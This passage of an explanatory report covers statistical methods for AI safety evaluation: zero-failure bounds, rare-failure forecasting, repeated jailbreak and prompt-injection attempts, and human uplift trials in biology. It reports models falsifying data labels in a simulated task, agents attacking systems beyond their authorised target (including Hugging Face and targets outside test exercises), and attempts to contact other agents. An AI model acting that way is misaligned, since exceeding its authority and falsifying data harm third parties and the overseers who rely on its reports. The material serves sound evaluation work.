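Keller and colleagues use generalised linear mixed models, which are well established in other fields, to estimate generalised accuracy more precisely. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability and each question has a difficulty. Ability minus difficulty gives the log-odds of a correct answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. The evaluator assumes that the difficulties of all possible questions follow a normal curve, then uses the test answers to estimate each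 model's ability and the spread of the curve. Finally, the evaluator averages the chance of a correct answer over the whole curve, including difficulties that no test question had.

Suppose Model M's ability is 2.1, and question difficulties average zero with a standard deviation of 1.5. Model M answers a question of average difficulty correctly 89% of the time. Its accuracy averaged over all questions is lower, at 82%, because hard questions reduce its accuracy by more than easy ones can raise it toward 100%.

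Keller and colleagues tried this on simulated data and on the answers of 22 leading models to three benchmarks. The mixed models gave scores similar to those from simple averaging, but with narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on assumptions that evaluators can only partly check, such as a normal distribution of question difficulty. The method also needs enough data. A developer with one model and one answer per question cannot tell a hard question from an unlucky answer, so it cannot estimate how much the questions vary in difficulty.

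Mixed models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In an example from NIST, AI models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks. On word problems about tables, the AI models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On logic problems, scores differed less between questions, but answers to the same question varied more.

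A 5% failure rate on a safety test could mean that every scenario fails one time in 20, or that one scenario in 20 fails every time. In the second case, an attacker can reliably exploit the scenarios that fail.

### When a test finds no failures

Many safety tests end without a single failure. The normal formula is useless in that case, but an upper bound is easy to derive. If a model fails with probability p on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%, since any higher failure rate would make a clean result even less likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives:

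p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 500 clean runs, the bound is 0.6%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so for large n the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

An upper bound of 0.6% is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 6,000 failures in a million uses. If the true rate were at the bound, another 500 uses would include at least one failure 95% of the time. A developer that wants to claim a rate below one in a million needs about three million runs without a failure.

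This formula is the one-sided version of Clopper-Pearson, which is usefully conservative here. The one-sided Wilson bound for the same 500 runs is lower, at 0.54%, but a model with that failure rate would have a 6.7% chance of passing all 500, more than the 5% the developer meant to allow.

Independence matters even more for a clean result than for an ordinary score. Suppose the 500 runs are 50 scenarios repeated ten times each, and the ten repeats of each scenario always give the same result. The nine extra runs of each scenario then add no information about other scenarios, so the developer effectively has 50 results, and the upper bound is 5.8%, or 58,000 failures in a million uses.

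An upper bound applies only to the task and prompt tested, so it can be correct and still be too low for another version of the prompt. OpenAI's system card gives an example. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models and looked for falsified data labels. It found none in 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.015%. In 10,000 runs without that explanation, Astra falsified labels 17 times, a rate of 0.17%, or about 11 times the bound.

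OpenAI also re-ran 54,218 past coding tasks by its own staff, with Astra generating the final turn of each. An automated monitor rated the severity of the behaviour from 0 to 4 and never gave a 4. If the tasks were independent, the upper bound on the rate of 4s would be about 55 in a million. This bound applies to the monitor's ratings rather than to the behaviour itself, so if the monitor caught only half of the worst cases, the bound on the behaviour would double to 110 in a million. OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because outside users set different tasks.

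### OpenAI's "0% of cases"

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch announcement, reports that on a different test the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, and that Astra did so in "0% of cases".

The test uses ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to exploit a software flaw to capture a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI selected some of the hardest problems and planted a second flag in a nearby part of the test infrastructure that the model had no permission to enter. It designed the test after an incident in which its agents, stuck on problems of this kind, attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI says it built no training exercises to target this test, which matters because a model trained on the planted flags could pass without learning to respect other limits.

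Neither the announcement nor the system card's written description of the test gives the number of runs. However, OpenAI also reports in the card that Astra "arguably attempted" to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases on the same test. That rate implies at least about 400 cases, because a single case among fewer would round to a higher percentage. If both figures come from the same runs, and those runs were independent, the upper bound is 0.75% or lower.

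The runs may not have been independent, though, because OpenAI may have run each problem many times. The table gives the bound for different numbers of independent results.

| Independent results, none a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures allowed in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 780,000 |
| 20 | 14% | 140,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 400 | 0.75% | 7,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
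| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

Which row applies depends on the claim. If the claim is about Astra's behaviour on these exact problems, every run counts. If it is about other very hard hacking problems, the safe choice is to count problems instead of runs. ExploitGym has 898 problems and OpenAI used only a subset, so this cautious bound cannot be lower than 0.33%. If the claim is that Astra respects the limits of its authority in general, it might be right to count different temptations. OpenAI planted flags in only two services, and the first row of the table shows that two clean results establish little.

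OpenAI acknowledges that the zero doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit on its authority in the real world. The UK AI Security Institute found a much higher rate in a related test, which used simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, a rate with a Wilson interval of about 9% to 15%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs, with an upper bound of 1.3%. Astra often considered that the exercises might be simulated, so its rate against real systems could be different.

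The comparison between the two models is better supported. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted flags in 55.4% of runs. If the test had at least 20 independent problems, chance could not plausibly explain a fall from that rate to zero. The announcement gives good evidence that Astra behaves much better than its predecessor on this test, but readers can't tell from it how close to zero Astra's true rate is.

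### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

Few developers can run three million tests, and a widely used model may answer billions of queries a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to predict failures at that scale from a few hundred or a few thousand test queries. The method relies on the fact that a model that refuses a query in testing might still comply on the ten-thousandth attempt. The paper calls the chance that a given query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. A few queries with high elicitation probabilities often account for most of the risk.

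The method comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The evaluator first estimates the elicitation probability p of every test query and converts it to a score, −log(−log p). Each of the ten highest scores is then plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. For many distributions, the points for the highest scores lie close to a straight line. The evaluator fits this line and extends it to queries too rare to appear in the test.

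This invented example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose 1 in 100 of Model M's test queries has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has one of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third between these points, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, the exponent will shrink by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst query in 10,000 would then have an exponent of about 2.7, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.8, which is a 1-in-60 chance of working each time someone sends it. Hardly any of the queries the developer tested would have had an elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000.

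Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some of the misses must have been very large. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full answers and searched them for telltale keywords, and the forecasts remained fairly accurate.

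The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, much better than the 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores. But a 95% upper bound should be too low at most 5% of the time. The method gives a best guess without an interval, and the paper lists uncertainty estimates as future work. The paper also checks the forecasts only on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would mean running them.

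*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that the forecast assumes the line stays straight all the way out to the size of the deployment, which is false for several common distributions, including the normal. Even if the line is straight for the queries in the test, the test can miss a rare kind of query. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of a kind that Model M handles badly. A test of 1,000 queries has only about a 10% chance of including one, while a deployment of a million queries would include about 100. If the test includes none, the fitted line describes only the other queries, and the forecast could be far too low.

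Other researchers estimate rare failures directly by making them more common in the test and then correcting for it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this with importance sampling. The researchers draw answers from an unsafe version of the model, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. If the unsafe version gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and the original is on average 2,000 times less likely to give those answers, the original's harmful rate is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The paper reports estimates of about that size from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. The estimate will tend to be too low if the original model has ways of failing that the unsafe version almost never shows.

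*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion by splitting a rare event into stages. If a model has a 1% chance of reaching each of three successive levels once it has reached the one before, its chance of reaching the last is one in a million, and the evaluator never has to estimate a probability below 1%. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) similarly concentrate sampling on unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure. They use the original model's internal signals to choose which answers to continue, so they don't need an unsafe version of the model.

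These methods make rare failures easier to measure, but an evaluator still has to choose the prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) finds that the resulting probabilities vary substantially between models and between sets of prompts. An estimate of one in a million should therefore come with a description of the prompts, just as an ordinary score should.

### Attackers who keep trying

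Every bound and forecast here assumes that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. A developer can try to ensure this for ordinary users by sampling test queries from past traffic. An attacker breaks the assumption by choosing each query based on the result of the last one. Suppose one prompt in a million gets past Model M's safeguards every time. A user who writes prompts at random has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer each time, and a test of 500 random prompts would almost certainly miss the problem. But an attacker who finds a working prompt can reuse it and post it online, and the failure rate among people who copy it is 100%.

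Jones and colleagues limited their experiments to attackers who do not adapt, but acknowledge that real attackers may adjust their queries to the model. Some of OpenAI's results show how much such adaptation can matter. On a fixed set of attack prompts about severe biological risks, Astra refused 98.2%, with a 95% interval of 96.8% to 99.5%. GPT-5.5 refused only 12% of the same prompts, because attacker programs had designed them to beat earlier GPT models. Astra's interval accounts for chance in the selection of prompts like these, but it can't account for prompts that attackers will write after practising on Astra.

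An attacker who can retry succeeds more often than the single-attempt rate suggests, even without changing the attack. If a model fails on 0.6% of independent attempts, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeds at least once about 9% of the time. The security company Gray Swan measured repeated attempts using hostile instructions hidden in material that Astra reads while working. Within 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports results by number of attempts for attackers who adapt over a conversation, and counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt.

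This suggests that, for deliberate misuse, it is better to measure the share of attackers who succeed within a stated limit on time and attempts. Each attacker then counts as one result, however many prompts they send, and the zero-failure formula works again as long as the attackers work separately and resemble the people of concern.

However, the samples become very small. Four private red-teaming organisations, which attack AI systems to find weaknesses, tested Astra's safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. If they were a random sample of equally capable attackers, the 95% upper bound on the share who would succeed would be 53%. They had more information about the safeguards than ordinary users get, so a typical attacker would probably do worse. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks, which it then took steps to block. Re-running those attacks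 can show whether the fix worked, but if they all fail, that is almost no evidence about whether the next attack would succeed, so calculating a new bound requires testing with new attackers.

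## Measuring how much a model helps a group of people

A test score measures what Model M can do alone, but a person using its answers has to understand and act on them. To measure how much the model adds, evaluators run a randomised uplift trial, in which they give it to some people, withhold it from others, and compare what the two groups achieve.

### How a randomised uplift trial works

The trial's entry rules determine who counts as a novice in practice. After recruiting enough people, evaluators assign each one to a group at random. If people chose for themselves, the most motivated or capable might pick the AI group, and evaluators could mistake their effort or ability for the model's help.

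The control group gets whatever people would use without the model. In Anthropic's trials, that is the internet. But search engines now show AI-written answers, and participants may use a chatbot without permission. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this contamination among the threats to such trials, along with model updates during a trial. Contamination makes uplift look smaller. If Model M raises the success rate from 15% to 30% and a fifth of the control group secretly uses it, the control group's rate rises to 18% and the measured uplift falls from 15 percentage points to 12.

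Evaluators should also define the outcome in advance and have it judged by people who do not know which group produced the work. They can then express uplift as the difference between the two success rates or as a risk ratio, one rate divided by the other. For Model M's rates of 30% and 15%, the difference is 15 percentage points and the risk ratio is 2.

The standard error of the difference between the two rates is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂). With 100 novices in each group, it is 5.8 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 26 points. For the ratio, evaluators usually work with its logarithm, whose standard error is √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂), where a and b are the numbers of people who succeeded in each group. Converting back to a ratio gives a 95% interval of 1.1 to 3.5. With only 20 people in each group and the same success rates, the intervals would be −10 to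 +40 points for the difference and 0.6 to 6.9 for the ratio.

Neither measure is enough alone. A risk ratio of 2 could mean a rise from one person in a million to two, or from 40% to 80%. The control group's success rate also limits how high the ratio can go. If 55% of the control group succeeds, the ratio cannot exceed about 1.8, even with a perfect model. A report that gives both groups' success rates lets readers calculate either measure.

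### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people in the Boston area worked alone on five tasks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two were a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and a measurement task.

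An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to an AI group and 76 to an internet group. The AI group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The internet group worked behind firewalls that blocked AI tools. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. Staff told participants the goal of each task but gave them no instructions for reaching it. The scientists who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

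Hong and colleagues accepted only people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. Of the participants, 81% were undergraduates. Half studied a biological science, so they already knew some biology from their courses. Another 32% studied a different science, engineering or mathematics, and 18% studied the humanities or something else. The result therefore describes mostly science students who could spare 20 hours a week for paid laboratory work.

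The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The table gives this result and the rates for each task. Some of those rates come from a summary by Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial.

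| Outcome | AI group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up in handling liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measurement task | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The difference in growing cells came closest, with a P value of 0.059, so an advantage at least this large would occur about 6% of the time if AI made no difference. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the same comparison was 80% against 63%, with a P value of 0.025.

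The choice between the two cell-growing results depends on which effect the reader wants to know. The analysis of all 153 people counts the 25 who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures, so it estimates the effect of offering someone AI. The smaller analysis comes closer to the effect on people who persist, as a determined attacker would. But AI may have influenced who stayed, so randomisation no longer fully protects that analysis from bias.

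### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

Hong and colleagues had expected much higher success rates. They planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and chose a sample large enough to detect that gap 90% of the time. In a companion survey, biology experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. So few people finished in either group that the trial could detect only a very large relative effect. Given five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13, roughly 2.6 times as many, for the difference to be statistically significant. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

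Just two more successes in the AI group would also have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18, making the model appear to help people instead of hindering them.

Calculated from the same counts, the difference between the groups is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +7. This interval excludes the 21.6-point gain the researchers had planned for. The planned ratio of 2.1 (40.4% divided by 18.8%) is still possible, because it is below the ratio's upper limit of 2.62. The trial is good evidence that AI did not enable a large additional share of these novices to finish in eight weeks, but AI may still have doubled a small chance of finishing.

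Participants' partial progress gives some evidence that AI helped. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people were counted at every step and had to complete the earlier steps to reach the later ones. A statistical model of how far each person got gave a probability of 81% to 96% that AI helped, depending on the task. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average.

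### Three ratios from one trial

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. The model assumes that AI's effects on the tasks are related, so data from the other tasks help estimate the effect on a task with few successes. It also accounts for differences in participants' skill. They used the model to estimate two more risk ratios.

| Risk ratio | 95% interval | What it estimates |
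|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 (confidence) | Completing all three core tasks, from the nine people who did |
| 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 (credible) | Completing all three core tasks, using evidence from all five tasks |
| 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 (credible) | Success at a typical new task of this kind, by people outside the trial |

The first two ratios are for the same achievement, but one is above 1 and the other is below. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and the Bayesian model uses this as evidence about the core sequence, giving a 78% probability that AI helped. The case for preferring its estimate depends on whether help with one task, such as growing cells, is informative about help with another, such as assembling DNA. The transcripts give some reason to doubt this, because participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often suggested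 the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA.

The third ratio is for a single task, so it is not a bound on uplift for completing a whole sequence. If a model raised the chance of success by a factor of 1.42 at each of three stages, the chance of passing all three would rise by a factor of about 2.9. The estimate also depends heavily on the statistical model's assumptions, because five tasks provide little information about how much uplift varies between tasks.

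The number 2.62 appears twice by chance. In the first row it is the upper limit of a confidence interval for the full sequence, and in the third it is the upper limit of a credible interval for one typical task. Hong and colleagues call the second figure a 95% credible upper bound, but it is the upper limit of a two-sided interval, so a one-sided 95% bound would be somewhat lower.

They also tested whether AI helped some people more than others. Because success rates on later tasks were low, they could do this only for growing cells, where they tested whether the effect of AI depended on nonverbal reasoning, earlier biology experience, earlier experience with language models, or use of YouTube. They found no significant difference in any of the four tests (P values from 0.12 to 0.90). But a trial that could barely detect an effect in the whole group had little chance of detecting a difference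 between subgroups, so these results do not show that AI helped everyone equally.

Participants may have gotten less help from the models than they could have. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to look at, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Heavier users did not succeed significantly more often at growing cells, but this is hard to interpret because people who are stuck may ask more questions. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, both because of this possible underuse and because newer models and better tools have since become available.

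### Larger gains on computer-based tasks

A second trial from the same month found far more uplift. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices computer-based biology problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the most involved. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

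The trial used different designs for two groups, 57 participants in all. Ten people without a science or engineering background worked through multiple-choice and written questions over two months, alternating between AI and internet-only from one task to the next. Each person worked under both conditions, so differences in talent largely cancel out. But the researchers fixed the alternation in advance instead of randomising it, and what someone learned on one task might have carried over to the next. The results for this group also rest on only ten people, however many questions each answered. The other 47 participants had a science or engineering background and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without AI, usually on a single coding task.

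On three of the four tests with an expert comparison, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so part of the novices' lead may come from having more time.

AI models working alone often outperform the novices using them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every uplift trial include a third condition with the AI alone, to show when this happens. It defines the uplift ratio as the performance of people with AI divided by that of people alone, and the synergy ratio as the performance of people with AI divided by the better of people alone and AI alone. If people score 10% alone and 40% with the model, and the model scores 60% alone, the uplift ratio is 4 but the synergy ratio is 0.67, and those people would have scored higher by copying the model's answers. Such a trial underestimates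 what someone could achieve after learning to rely on the model, so its uplift ratio shouldn't be used as an upper bound for such a person.

The two trials used models from roughly the same generation, so better AI probably doesn't explain the gap between their results. The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. A model can complete a question-answering task by giving the correct answer, but laboratory work also requires a person to do physical tasks such as keeping cells alive. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two trials, similarly suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

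The studies also measured different outcomes. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on separate problems, where each correct answer counts, while Hong and colleagues' main outcome required success at three difficult tasks in a row. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so they may have used the models more effectively than students with four hours of training. No trial has given the same people both kinds of task, so nobody knows how much of the gap each difference explains.

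The upper limit for a typical laboratory task, 2.62, is just below the lower limit for computer-based tasks, 2.63. The trials estimate different quantities, so their results don't contradict each other. For the same reason, a developer cannot use the laboratory result to bound how much a model helps with planning, or the computer result to claim that novices can now do the physical work.

### Small trials in developers' reports

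Trials this large are rare, and developers' own reports have described much smaller ones. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial for only one, Anthropic. Anthropic's two-day weapons-planning trial for Claude Opus 4 had 8 to 10 people in each group, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Vaccaro and colleagues also count earlier trials by OpenAI, with 25 people in each group, and by Meta.

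A study with ten people per group can detect only very large effects on a pass-or-fail outcome. If nobody in the control group succeeds, at least four of the ten people with AI must succeed for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Developers therefore usually grade the plans and compare average scores, which gets more information from a small sample. Even so, the 95% interval for the difference between two groups of ten extends above and below the estimate by almost one standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores are spread.

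Vaccaro and colleagues report that in the Claude Opus 4 trial, people who used that model wrote plans that scored 2.5 times as high as the control group's, a statistically significant difference. People who used the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same trial scored 1.5 times as high as the control group, which was not significant. They also report a significant ratio of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in an earlier Anthropic trial of plan-drafting. The difference between 2.1 and 1.5 for the same model could be due to chance or to differences between the trials, but either way, a single ratio from a trial of this size is weak evidence of how much a model helps.

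A ratio of average scores also doesn't directly measure how much more likely people are to succeed, as a risk ratio does, because a plan with 2.5 times the score may still fail. It depends on the marking scheme too. If the two groups average 50 and 20 points, the ratio is 2.5. If the graders add 20 points to every plan for clear writing, the ratio drops to 1.75, although the model's help has not changed. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio partly because it has no units and so can be compared across tasks, but that comparison is safe only if the scales have meaningful zeros.

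Anthropic reported a trial with experts in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. Six people had only the internet, ten used Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve used a version of Claude Mythos Preview without the usual safeguards.

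The protocols written with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found the Mythos Preview protocols significantly better than the internet group's. The company had said beforehand that it would treat an average below 1.8 as notable. In an earlier trial, protocols written with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than those written with its successor, Opus 4.6. Participants in the earlier trial could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may explain some of the difference, as may chance. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 failures in five runs without a person, so the biologists seem to have added little to what it could do alone.

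None of the twelve biologists produced a complete protocol. Applying the formula for tests without failures, but counting successes instead of failures, gives a 95% upper bound of 22% on the share of such biologists who would produce one. So as many as one in five could succeed even though the average is far from the company's warning level. For misuse that takes only one capable person, the share who succeed matters more than the average.

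In another trial in the same system card, ten biologists used Claude Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario, spending up to 16 hours on it. Expert graders judged no plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed, which gives an upper bound of 26% on the rate of such plans. Anthropic calls this an uplift trial, but it relied on the graders' judgement of how much the model had helped and on comparison with earlier models, not with a group working without AI.

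### Testing or describing

Some researchers doubt that uplift studies should aim for statistical precision. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished a three-day task on their first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. The ratio of completion rates is 3, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 20. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of ChatGPT.

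The researchers concluded that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They prefer detailed records of what people do at each stage and where they go wrong. During preparations for the pilot, for example, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. This observation, which a risk ratio would not have captured, led the researchers to suggest that developers could limit misuse by having models refuse to give detailed instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

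They also argue that regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer from such studies. This is hard to reconcile with the thresholds in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies. Someone has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a description of where novices went wrong does not show how many would have succeeded.

Vaccaro and colleagues want more statistical rigour because most behavioural research is designed to avoid false alarms, while in safety testing they consider it worse to miss a model that gives an attacker decisive help. They ask evaluators to choose the smallest effect that would be a safety concern and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. When a trial finds no significant difference, they want an equivalence test, which checks whether the data exclude effects beyond a limit set in advance.

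The number of people needed depends almost entirely on the size of the effect the trial is meant to detect. If 6.6% of the control group succeeds, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, a one-sided test at the 5% level requires roughly 45 people per group for a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold increase, and about 440 per group for a doubling. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of an effect worth detecting. The Boston trial was large enough by that standard, and its upper limit of 2.62 excludes a fivefold increase in completing the core tasks. It was far too small to reliably detect a doubling. Much of the dispute over statistical power is about how large an increase would be dangerous.

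Their ratio is also unreliable when nobody in the control group succeeds, which may be when the danger is greatest. The ratio is then infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new capability. But if only one person succeeds, out of 77 using AI and 76 without it, there is about an even chance that this person would be in the AI group even if AI made no difference. In such cases the success rate with AI, along with its upper bound, is more useful than the ratio.

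*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05, and asks researchers to emphasise the size of an effect and its interval. The stricter level makes false positives less likely, but it also makes real uplift easier to miss unless evaluators recruit about 50% more people. It suits a scientist claiming to have discovered an effect better than a developer claiming that a model is safe. A developer can avoid choosing between the two levels by reporting the upper bound, which shows readers how much uplift the trial failed to rule out.

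Romero-Severson and colleagues propose a rule for sample size that doesn't depend on statistical significance. The number of people in the AI group should be about one divided by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure. If that probability is 1%, the group needs 100 people, which they reason would let evaluators see uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one such case. The rule of three, which also applies to repeated tests of a model, gives about 300 people for a 95% chance.

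Trials of that size are too slow to repeat for every model release. Hong and colleagues finished their sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. Both sides of the dispute therefore suggest using a few large trials to make cheaper tests more informative. Romero-Severson and colleagues would identify the points where AI helped people and turn them into a benchmark for later models. Vaccaro and colleagues would fit a regression that predicts uplift from a model's benchmark scores, and run new human trials when the prediction passes a set level. So far there is little data for fitting that regression, because the published trials Vaccaro and colleagues list differ in task, scoring and participants, and several report no ratio.

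## Breaking results down by subgroup

If Model M raises novices' chance of success by 5 percentage points on average, every novice may have gained 5 points, or one in ten may have gained 50 and the rest nothing. The second case is far more worrying, but the average is the same in both.

A confidence interval for an average doesn't measure how much results vary between subgroups, however narrow it is. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed tests in which a language model ranked equally qualified job candidates. For each job, they compared the selection rates for white men and Black men by dividing the lower rate by the higher, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. The average ratio was 0.763, with a 95% interval from 0.759 to 0.768, but the ratios for single jobs ranged from 0.042 to 1. Nobody could have worked out from the average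 that 55% of the rankings had ratios below 0.8, which a common rule of thumb treats as discriminatory.

Risk can differ between groups because a model answers them differently, or because the same answer is more dangerous for some people. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) describes weight-loss advice to weigh oneself once or twice a week and measure one's waist every two weeks. This is ordinary advice for most adults, but it could trigger a relapse in one of the study's invented users, a 17-year-old recovering from anorexia. Groups may also differ in how much they use a model, so equal risk per conversation can still lead to unequal harm.

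### Testing the difference between two groups

An evaluator with a long participant questionnaire can split the sample in dozens of ways, and some split will probably show a striking difference by chance. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives the joking example of a researcher who gets a disappointing P value of 0.14, then splits the sample at the median father's age and gets 0.048. Evaluators should therefore fix the subgroups in advance, as they do the overall population.

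Letting an algorithm choose the groups is only a partial solution. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) clustered chatbot users by loneliness, self-esteem and three other measures into a "vulnerable" group of 31 and a "non-vulnerable" group of 47. The clustering used survey answers from the first day, so later outcomes could not influence it. But the algorithm might set the boundary elsewhere in another sample, so it is hard to say whom the result describes. Groups of this size also give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between them only if it is at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

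Suppose a trial of Model M has 75 people in each arm, about half of whom are biology students, and roughly 50% of participants succeed. In the table, N is the total number of people (150) and σ is the standard deviation of one person's result, which is 0.5 when half succeed.

| Quantity | Formula for the standard error | Standard error | Effect the trial has an 80% chance of detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
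| Average uplift | 2σ/√N | 8 points | 23 points |
| Uplift within one half of the sample | 2σ/√(N/2) | 12 points | 32 points |
| Difference in uplift between the halves | 4σ/√N | 16 points | 46 points |

Suppose the biology students gain 25 points (95% interval 2 to 48) and the others gain 15 (−8 to 38). Only the biology students' gain is statistically significant. To compare the groups, the evaluator has to test the difference between the two gains, dividing it by √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the groups' standard errors. The difference is 10 points, with a 95% interval from −22 to 42, so the trial provides almost no evidence that the groups differ. It would be a mistake to conclude from the separate results that Model M helps only biology students. According to Data Colada, researchers very often make this mistake, and it lets studies that are too small appear to work.

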